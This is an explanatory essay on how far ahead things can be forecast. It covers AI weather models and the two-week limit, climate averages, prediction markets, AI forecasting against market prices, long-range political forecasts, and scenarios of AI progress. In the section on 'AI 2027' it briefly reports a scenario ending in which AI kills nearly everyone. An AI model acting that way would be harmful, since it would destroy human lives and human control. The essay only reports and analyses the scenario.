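It was also about 5% better than WeatherNext 2, which Google had published little more than a year earlier. A 5% gain means that a forecast stays equally accurate for about six hours longer. Six hours is a small improvement, but it came at roughly twice the traditional pace of about one day per decade. The benefit can be larger for particular kinds of weather. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's AI can give an extra day of warning for cyclones.

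Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated both how often weather records were broken and by how much. This fits a common worry that a model trained on past weather will fail when something unprecedented happens. However, the models they tested each gave a single forecast, which their training pulls towards the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast, one of those models, was trained to minimise squared error, so its best forecast is the average outcome, as in the two-case example of irreducible error. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C, it should forecast 39°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it.

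In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that produce a range of forecasts. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, so much of that gap came from a bias that is easy to fix. The AI models still had better Brier scores after the correction.

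*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten days ahead. Four AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold in almost every test, but their lead on wind records shrank at longer horizons and for more extreme records. Both studies compare AI systems with the physics-based ensemble only for 2022. The results are good evidence that AI weather models can forecast conditions somewhat outside the range of their training data, at least for temperature.

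### Better models or better measurements?

A weather forecast can go wrong because of flaws in the model, which cause learning error, or errors in the initial conditions, which come mostly from missing information. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that forecast errors would roughly double each day even with a perfect model, and that flaws in the model make them grow faster. Most progress in AI forecasting so far has come from better models, but Gupta and colleagues expect further gains of this kind to become harder, which makes better initial conditions more important.

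Their own experiment shows how much initial conditions matter. They trained an AI system to estimate the state of the atmosphere directly from observations, without a physics-based model, and then gave its estimates to existing AI forecasting models. They estimate that errors in AI-made initial conditions are still about twice as large as those in ERA5, but the forecasts lost less than a day of useful range. The pinball formula implies about the same loss, because an error that doubles daily reaches any given size one day sooner if it starts twice as large. By the same reasoning, halving today's initial errors would extend the useful range by only about a day.

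More recent data also help. WeatherNext 3 still uses six-hourly analyses, but it also takes in new satellite images every hour, which makes its rain forecasts accurate for two or three hours longer. Most AI weather models depend on physics-based models for both training data and initial conditions, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*.

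### Where the two-week limit comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the idea of a two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, small errors doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate suggested that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks.

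In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that such a limit might be absolute. In pinball, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of predictable bounces, so there is no final limit in principle. Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster, because gusts and clouds change much more quickly than large storms, so each improvement would extend the forecast by less.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an error the size of a thunderstorm takes four days to spoil the forecast of large weather systems. An error the size of a cloud takes two days to grow to the size of a thunderstorm, an error the size of a gust takes one day to grow to the size of a cloud, and each smaller size takes half as long again. The total is

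4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 8 days

The forecast never stays accurate for more than eight days, however small the initial error is. Researchers call this the real butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged, so it can't establish how many days ahead weather can be predicted. Researchers using more realistic models later found somewhat longer limits. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing the errors in current initial conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts only to about 15 days in the middle latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States. In other studies, tiny differences between two simulations stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. The average of an ensemble can keep some skill for about 23 days,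 because averaging removes details that are no longer predictable.

### Finding the right start after the event

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit by working backwards from the outcome. They used GraphCast and 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they did the following:

1. They ran a forecast from ERA5's initial conditions and compared it with what happened next, according to ERA5.
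2. They calculated how a small change to each initial value would affect the forecast's error.
3. They changed all the values slightly in the directions that reduced the error, and repeated this up to 100 times.
4. They began by fitting only the first two days, then added three days at a time until the forecast fitted the next 14 days as closely as possible.

The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, so the typical error fell by about 63%. The squared error fell by at least 77% in each of the 732 forecasts. The changes to the initial conditions were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis, so the new conditions were plausible.

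For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. The forecasts then kept detectable skill at predicting large-scale pressure patterns for 33 days. Their correlation with the actual departures from normal stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for practical usefulness, for 27.5 days.

Vonich and Hakim describe this as proof that initial conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for about a month. They needed to know the weather of the following weeks to find those conditions, so the result is not a forecast. A forecaster today has a vast number of possible starting points that fit the observations about equally well, and can't tell which will turn out to be right.

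The 33 days are also less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had fitted the first 32. When they fitted only 14 days, the advantage over ordinary forecasts disappeared near day 30. But anyone who has seen the first 14 days of weather could start a new forecast on day 14, and that forecast might well be useful for another week or more.

Forecasters also cannot reuse the corrections from past cases. The best corrections for temperature, wind and pressure patterns changed so quickly that the correlation between corrections one to one and a half days apart was only about a third. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction from all 732 cases to the usual initial conditions, the error fell by only 1–2%.

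Forecasting centres already adjust their estimate of the atmosphere to fit recent observations. Fitting observations from a longer period would use more information, but a 1998 study by Swanson and colleagues found that flaws in the model limit the benefit.

### Correcting the start or correcting the model?

If the new initial conditions were simply closer to the truth, they should help any good model. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different developer and design. The new conditions cut the squared error of its four-day forecasts by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and the benefit to Pangu-Weather shrank for longer forecasts.

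This suggests that the search corrected some real errors in ERA5 but also adjusted the starting conditions to compensate for GraphCast's own flaws. Those adjustments could worsen the forecasts of a model without the same flaws. The 21% may understate the real correction, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, or overstate it, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its flaws.

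In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the initial conditions alone and instead made small changes to GraphCast itself, fitted separately to each known outcome. The forecasts improved by a similar amount to those in the first experiment, so the first experiment's success doesn't show that bad initial conditions caused most of the original error.

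They then adjusted both together, but kept a change to the initial conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%. This seems a promising way to find real errors in past analyses, but it also requires knowing the outcome.

### The missing butterfly

AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) added smaller and smaller errors to the initial conditions of several models. In the physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the usual AI models, errors of every size grew at about the same steady rate. These AI models are chaotic, but they lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz based his argument for an absolute limit on prediction.

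The researchers traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast features of the weather. They tested the explanation on Lorenz's simple mathematical system, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale weather. They trained AI models on data with different amounts of detail and compared the models' forecasts of the slow variables.

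| | Trained on slow variables, with long time steps | Trained on all variables, with short time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Lower | About 7 times higher |
| Growth rate of small errors | About 8 times lower than in the real system | Close to the real system |
| Prediction of the past | Works for a while | Breaks down quickly |

Leaving out detail improved the forecasts. A model trained only on the slow variables can learn the average effect of the fast ones without tracking them, so errors in the fast variables can't spread and ruin its forecast.

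The last row of the table is another sign that these models don't behave like the real system. Friction and mixing can't be undone, so a physics-based simulation run backwards in time soon produces nonsense. Yet Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI model to predict earlier weather from later weather, and its predictions were useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a similar model.

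They also tested four versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew quickly, as they do in physics-based models, and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This fits their explanation but is weaker evidence than the experiment with Lorenz's system. The one-hour version feeds its output back 24 times as often as the 24-hour version, so its own mistakes also have more chances to build up.

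Vonich and Hakim knew that tiny errors do not grow rapidly in GraphCast, but they argue that this may not be a defect. GraphCast could follow the real weather for weeks, so they think large weather patterns are probably predictable for at least that long, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on them.

The experiment with Lorenz's system weakens this argument. The researchers knew the system's true rules, and small errors in it grew quickly and spread to the slow variables. The coarse AI model still forecast well, even though errors grew far more slowly in the model than in the system itself. Good forecasts from a model with slow error growth therefore don't show that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

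The result of Vonich and Hakim's search still stands, since they compared GraphCast with a record of the real weather rather than another simulation. But it shows only that a suitable starting point exists for GraphCast, not that any measurement could identify that point in advance.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues haven't proved the two-week limit either. Most of the evidence that tiny errors grow so quickly in the atmosphere comes from physics-based models, which have flaws of their own. The strongest evidence against the limit would be a series of accurate, detailed forecasts made three or four weeks ahead, using only the observations available at the time. Nobody has yet shown how to make such forecasts.

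### From next month's weather to the climate decades ahead

Beyond two weeks, forecasters rely increasingly on conditions that change slowly, such as ocean temperature. Forecasting two to six weeks ahead is difficult because the initial state of the atmosphere no longer helps much and the influence of the ocean and land is still weak. Beucler and colleagues call this range a "predictability desert".

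ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes the centre's experimental AI model for forecasting several weeks ahead. The model predicts 24 hours at a time instead of six, so that fewer errors build up, and is about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in weeks two to six. On November 29, 2026, it forecast that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal in much of Europe. ECMWF cautions that this is a shift in the odds, not a precise forecast.

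In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue that most AI weather models do badly after two weeks largely because their training rewards them for predicting fine details that are no longer predictable at that range. Their own model predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It was about as good as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

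Climate scientists predict averages and other statistics over many years, rather than the weather on a particular day. These statistics depend mainly on lasting influences such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Similarly, we can be almost certain in January that July will be warmer in London, because the sun will be higher in the sky, even though nobody can say whether July 10 will be sunny.

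Averaging also removes much of the chance variation. Suppose that a city's average July temperature typically varies by 1.5°C from year to year. If the years are independent, the average of 30 Julys varies by only

1.5 / √30 ≈ 0.27°C

A warming of 1°C could easily go unnoticed in a single July, but it is more than three times the chance variation in the 30-year average of July temperatures. Errors in today's measurements of wind and cloud hardly affect forecasts of that average, though they have a much larger effect on forecasts of which Julys will be hot.

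Climate predictions are conditional, because future greenhouse gas levels depend on how much people choose to emit. The conditions they describe may also have no precedent in the weather records. ERA5 gives an AI tens of thousands of examples of how the weather changes in six hours, but only one example of how the climate has responded to modern emissions. Greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use all changed over the same decades, so a model that learns only from this record may confuse their effects.

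According to Beucler and colleagues, researchers recently compared AI climate models by giving them the actual sea temperatures from 1979 to 2024. Several models reproduced the main features of the atmosphere in those years, but some underestimated how much it had warmed. When the researchers changed sea temperatures by the same amount everywhere, which has never happened, the models' results diverged.

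Developers can give an AI more examples by training it on physics-based simulations of other climates. Tests on further simulations show whether the AI has learned to imitate the physics-based model, but not whether that model is right about the Earth. Physics-based models still give different estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause.

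## Years and decades: long-range forecasts and detailed scenarios

Climate scientists can forecast average conditions decades ahead because they know much of the physics that determines them. Forecasters of politics and technology have no comparable equations. They also rarely learn whether their long-range methods work, because few people have scored forecasts made 10 or 25 years earlier.

### Prediction markets from an hour to a year ahead

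The largest study of accuracy at different horizons (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) covers 1,014,122 forecasts made over a decade on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts had horizons from hours to years and were well calibrated overall, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). But Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026) reports that probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

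The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reported that calibration appears early, when information is still scarce, and concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". That goes too far, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much, as Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*. A forecaster who says 50% a year ahead, and 90% or 10% on the last day, can be calibrated both times, while the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. The published abstract says only that the forecasts gave informative estimates.

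Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that calibration itself gets worse at longer horizons. Le took 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and fitted this equation to groups of them, where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match the true chances. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. Averaged over all subjects on Kalshi, b was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. At that longer range, a price of 70 cents meant a true chance of about 75%. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for each subject, taking a as 0.

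| Subject on Kalshi | b in the last hour | b more than a month ahead | True chance at 70 cents, more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.96 | 69% |

Le's result is less favourable to markets than the PNAS study's, possibly because Le counted trades, which gives busy markets more weight, and left out prices below 5 cents or above 95.

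This bias is a learning error, and anyone with enough past prices can correct it. The gain would be modest. Correcting a 70% forecast lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0025 if the true chance is 75%, and by about 0.012 if it is 81%. The rest of the error in a price set months ahead has other causes, including events that haven't happened yet.

### How AI compares with the market over time

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten AI models with market prices at five points in the life of each of 150 Kalshi markets. The models could search the web for pages from before the forecast date, but did not see the price. Their score was

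1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

so zero means equal accuracy and a positive score means that the model beat the market. The averages in this table are worked out from the scores of the individual models.

| Share of the market's life that has passed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of ten models | Average gain from web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.17 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 25% | +0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
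| 50% | −0.14 | −0.49 | 0.23 |
| 75% | −0.17 | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| 99% | −0.83 | −1.11 | 1.18 |

The models did best at the longest horizon, but only in comparison with the market. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri suggest that when a market has just opened, few people have traded, so a model can find public information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Later the price combines many people's knowledge and is much harder to beat.

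Part of the pattern arises because the score is relative to the market's error. Near the outcome that error is very small, so a slightly larger one gives the model a very low score. If the market's Brier score is 0.02 and the model's is 0.037, the model scores −0.85. The same effect inflates the last figure for web search, though it makes sense that news matters more just before an outcome than three months earlier.

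Half of these markets lasted less than about 89 days, and none lasted a full year. ForecastBench held its first round in July 2024, so its first three-year forecasts won't come due until July 2027, and its first ten-year forecasts until July 2034. Good Judgment is right that the results so far lean towards short horizons, and nobody yet has a record of how a modern AI system performs on forecasts of three years or more.

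### Nuclear weapons and borders 25 years ahead

The best test of long-range forecasting used human forecasters. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of them to predict world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

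The researchers asked forecasters one set of questions about which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test, and another about which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. They picked these subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", because both change slowly and have known causes. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead.

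*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later commentary (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), reported how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where change occurred than to a case where it did not. Guessing would produce a rate of 0.5.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
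| Borders | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' forecasts of nuclear weapons were almost as good at 25 years as at five. Their average Brier score over all horizons was 0.034, less than half the 0.078 they would have got by giving every country the overall base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, against 0.128 for the base rate.

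Brier scores got worse by about 0.002 for each extra year forecast ahead on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. Forecasting 25 years ahead instead of 5 therefore added about 0.04 to the error on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders.

Only 47 people took part, 15 of them specialists in nuclear weapons, and they answered quickly. The specialists' success also depends on very few events, because only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. Specialists gave these three average chances of 71–75% over 25 years, compared with 51–54% from the other forecasters. But the specialists also gave Iran 52%, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody knows how close Iran came.

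Nuclear weapons probably stayed predictable because building a bomb requires particular materials, technology and political motives, so an expert can check which countries have them. Borders, by contrast, change for many unrelated local reasons. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whom Tetlock and colleagues discuss, calls the difference "causal regularity". He says expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, adds that nuclear weapons are a technical subject, so even a well-informed newspaper reader is likely to miss something important.

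Treisman also found that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. Development may make democracy more likely eventually but still be a poor guide to what will happen next year. As with climate averages, the effect of a slow cause can become clear once short-term accidents even out.

Some old forecasts of slow trends have also held up. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by then. The real figures were about 6.15 billion and 370, so both forecasts were within 4%. At least for carbon dioxide, this is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change would have missed by only about 12%.

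Long horizons also require forecasters to add up risk correctly. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% risk in each five-year period becomes a 41% risk over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. An AI can easily avoid this mistake, but it still needs a good estimate of the five-year risk, which may change during those 25 years.

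### The shortage of scored forecasts

A forecaster who predicts events a month ahead can learn from 120 rounds of results in a decade, while one who predicts ten years ahead waits the whole decade for the first round. This lack of feedback is a different problem from the missing facts about families or the missing measurements of the air, because even a forecaster with perfect information about the present needs past examples to learn what that information implies about 2050.

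Luke Muehlhauser wrote the Open Philanthropy review to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He mainly found that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. In 1964, for instance, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. For example, two sources gave substantially different figures for the number of Americans aged 14 or older in 2000.

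Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but overconfident if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser could seldom compare the forecasts with a simple method such as extending the trend, so he couldn't tell whether the successful ones had been difficult to make. He commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, with a target of at least 400, but found its results difficult to learn from too.

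His review predates the scoring of the 25-year forecasts, which avoid several of these problems. But forecasts by a few dozen people on two subjects provide little data for training or testing an AI.

### How far pastcasting can help

Pastcasting seems to avoid the long wait to score long-range forecasts. Developers could give an AI only what people knew in 1990, ask it about 2015, and score the answer immediately. They could do this thousands of times.

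A modern language model has read about 2015, and telling it to ignore what it knows may not work. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) uses old prediction markets to detect when a model is relying on hindsight. Suppose the market favoured one candidate but another won. A model that picks the favourite is probably reasoning from what people knew at the time, while one that picks the winner may be remembering the result. One such answer proves little, since a good forecaster sometimes backs an outsider, but a model that repeatedly picks winners the market didn't favour is suspect. The researchers looked for features inside Google's Gemma 3 27B that go with each kind of answer, so they could steer the model away from hindsight.

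Search tools can also leak information from after the forecast date. *AI forecasting in 2026* says this may have happened in an earlier test, through confusion about when a model's training data ended or wrong dates on articles in Google's index. Leaks are particularly damaging in tests of long-range forecasts, because almost any text from 2015 would reveal something that people in 1990 wanted to know.

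The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. If that date were 1990, the model would be trained on far less text than current ones and would probably reason less well, so its score might underestimate what a modern AI could do.

Even with a perfect filter, history contains few independent examples of long periods. A thousand questions about the years from 1990 to 2015 all draw on the same events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, the spread of the internet and the financial crisis. A model that learned to expect those events might do well on all of them but badly on questions about the next 25 years. The past century contains only four separate 25-year periods. Pastcasting is therefore most useful for horizons of weeks or months, where there are many fairly independent examples, and for slow trends with records from many countries.

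### A history of the future, written in 2021

Long-range forecasts usually concern one event at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made a more ambitious forecast in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He wrote a history of AI for the year 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. The result is a chain of forecasts, but without the probabilities needed to apply the chain rule.

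| Year | Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began charging for a better version in February 2023 |
| 2023 | The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, amid enormous hype | GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and cost more than $100 million to train. The hype was enormous |
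| 2024 | Companies stop building much larger models, and the hype begins to fade | The largest known models grew little that year, but much larger ones followed in early 2025. Investment kept rising |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants that can act for their users arrive, after training on many games | Such agents did arrive, but developers trained them largely on programming and other computer work |

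This is a remarkable record for a forecast written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo got the direction right in most rows and was close on the dates for the first two years. His date for Diplomacy was three years too late, he was wrong about the hype fading, and he was only half right about how agents would learn.

The score depends heavily on who picks the claims. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors later introduced another scenario, they said this one had correctly predicted expensive training runs, American controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step before answering. A list of successes can't show how many other claims failed. Some claims are also too vague to grade. Kokotajlo expected AI-assisted propaganda and censorship to help divide the internet along political lines, which a generous reader could call correct in almost any year.

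Predicting the direction is also much easier than predicting the date. Suppose a forecaster's date estimates are right on average, but the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. An event will then fall within six months of its estimated date only about 20% of the time. Such a forecast is precise enough to help people prepare for AI assistants at some point in the decade, but not to choose the month to launch a product.

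### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario about an invented American company called OpenBrain. It includes these dated claims:

- **Mid-2025.** AI agents are useful but unreliable assistants. They score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software.
- **Early 2026.** OpenBrain's AI makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster.
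- **Mid-2026.** China's government takes control of the country's leading AI research and concentrates it at one site.
- **Late 2026.** AI takes some jobs, especially from junior programmers, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year.
- **February 2027.** Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.
- **March 2027.** An AI becomes a better programmer than any human.
- **December 2027.** AI is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every mental task.

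The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control.

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the first part of the scenario itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. Leading models scored about 75% on the software test in August 2025 and 81% in November, so the prediction of 85% by mid-2025 was too high but not unreasonable.

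If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028. This calculation assumes that the same slowdown applies to everything, which may well be wrong. Progress in the scenario speeds up once AI does much of the research, and a small error about when that begins has a large effect on later dates.

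The graders wrote the forecasts themselves, which gave them a reason to be lenient, but they still reported that progress had been slower than predicted. A bigger problem is that the claims for 2025 were the easiest to get right, because they mostly extend trends already visible in April 2025. The later steps include a theft, a government takeover and decisions by a handful of people in one company, which have few or no precedents. Success on the early claims is some evidence that the authors understand the technology, but little evidence that they can predict what the Chinese government will do.

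The whole chain of events was never likely to happen as written, but the scenario can still be useful. Readers who learn from it that AI might start to speed up its own development can plan for that, whether it happens in 2027 or 2031. The scenario would be more useful as a forecast if it gave a probability for each turning point and described what would happen if events went the other way. The two endings cover both outcomes of one decision, but there is no version in which, for example, the theft doesn't happen.

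Most AI predictions are much harder to grade than these. The AI Digest asked people in a survey to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. According to Epoch AI, many people say AI has been moving fast, but few say exactly how fast or whether anyone predicted it.

### Why have forecasts of AI progress been too slow?

*AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress than has occurred, but other forecasters have more often predicted slower progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem before the end of the year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, AI helped find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

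One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in 20. Alexander also reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts. People remember the misses, and a list of failed forecasts, like the one by Ben Todd that Alexander links to, doesn't show how many others were fine.

Some good evidence suggests that the misses are ordinary errors. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted 32 milestones, and six years on it judged the predictions "just right" overall, neither too fast nor too slow. The PNAS study found that forecasts about technology gave events too high a probability, so forecasters don't seem to underestimate new technology in general.

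However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116.

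A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to give an earlier date next year, they should give it now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests a bias, although a single large surprise can also move many forecasts at once. The dates are also unreliable, because changing the wording of the question can move them by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift from 2060 to 2047.

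Forecasters on Metaculus have also done poorly on questions about AI. According to *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, the community's average Brier score was 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 in the site's artificial intelligence category, barely better than always saying 50%. Metaculus's own prediction, which the site calculates separately, scored 0.168 in the same category, so at least some of the community's error was probably avoidable. The category doesn't include every question about AI on the site, though.

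The simplest explanation for a bias is that forecasters rely on base rates from a time when people did the work. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 26 years since the list appeared. That is a rate of about 4% a year, close to the 5% forecast. The forecasters may have reached their number in some other way, but if they did start from this record, it was the wrong one to use because it came from a time before AI could do the work.

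Judging AI by its current weaknesses can go wrong in a similar way. In 2023 Jessica Taylor posed a word puzzle and predicted that, even if AI could solve it by 2025, AI would probably still fail some similar puzzle that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she later graded this prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason before answering. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes two common ways to forecast AI. One is to extend the trend in what AI can do. The other, which Erdil thinks forecasters also need, is to ask how hard a task fundamentally is, for instance by looking at how much training data exists for it.

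Extending trends only helps if the trends are estimated correctly. Bio Anchors, an influential 2020 model of AI timelines, underestimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Effective compute combines spending on chips, their price, the length of training runs and improvements in algorithms. Because these factors multiply, small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If each of the four grew 10% faster per year than a model assumed, effective compute would be 46% higher than forecast after one year and nearly seven times as high as forecast after five.

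If AI helps to build better AI, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and progress could be faster than even an accurate past trend would predict. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every six months, growing 16-fold in two years and 256-fold in four. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the measure grows about 29-fold in two years and about 40,000-fold in four. The two cases look much alike at first, so forecasters who extend the trend would discover their mistake late.

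This feedback can't explain the older errors, because Bio Anchors and the expert surveys date from before AI did much AI research. It also fits 2025 poorly, since *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up research and its numbers for that year were still too high. Feedback is a more plausible cause of the surprises in 2026, but outsiders can only guess how strong it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the leading companies measure how much AI speeds up their own research, which they call the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

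The best explanation so far therefore seems to be that forecasters relied on the human record and had some bad luck. AI forecasters made the same mistake as people, perhaps because they learned from the same record. The two main explanations imply different future errors. If the problem is old base rates, forecasters will keep missing things that AI does for the first time but do fairly well on measures with a steady trend. If feedback is growing, forecasts based on trends will also fall short, and by more each year.
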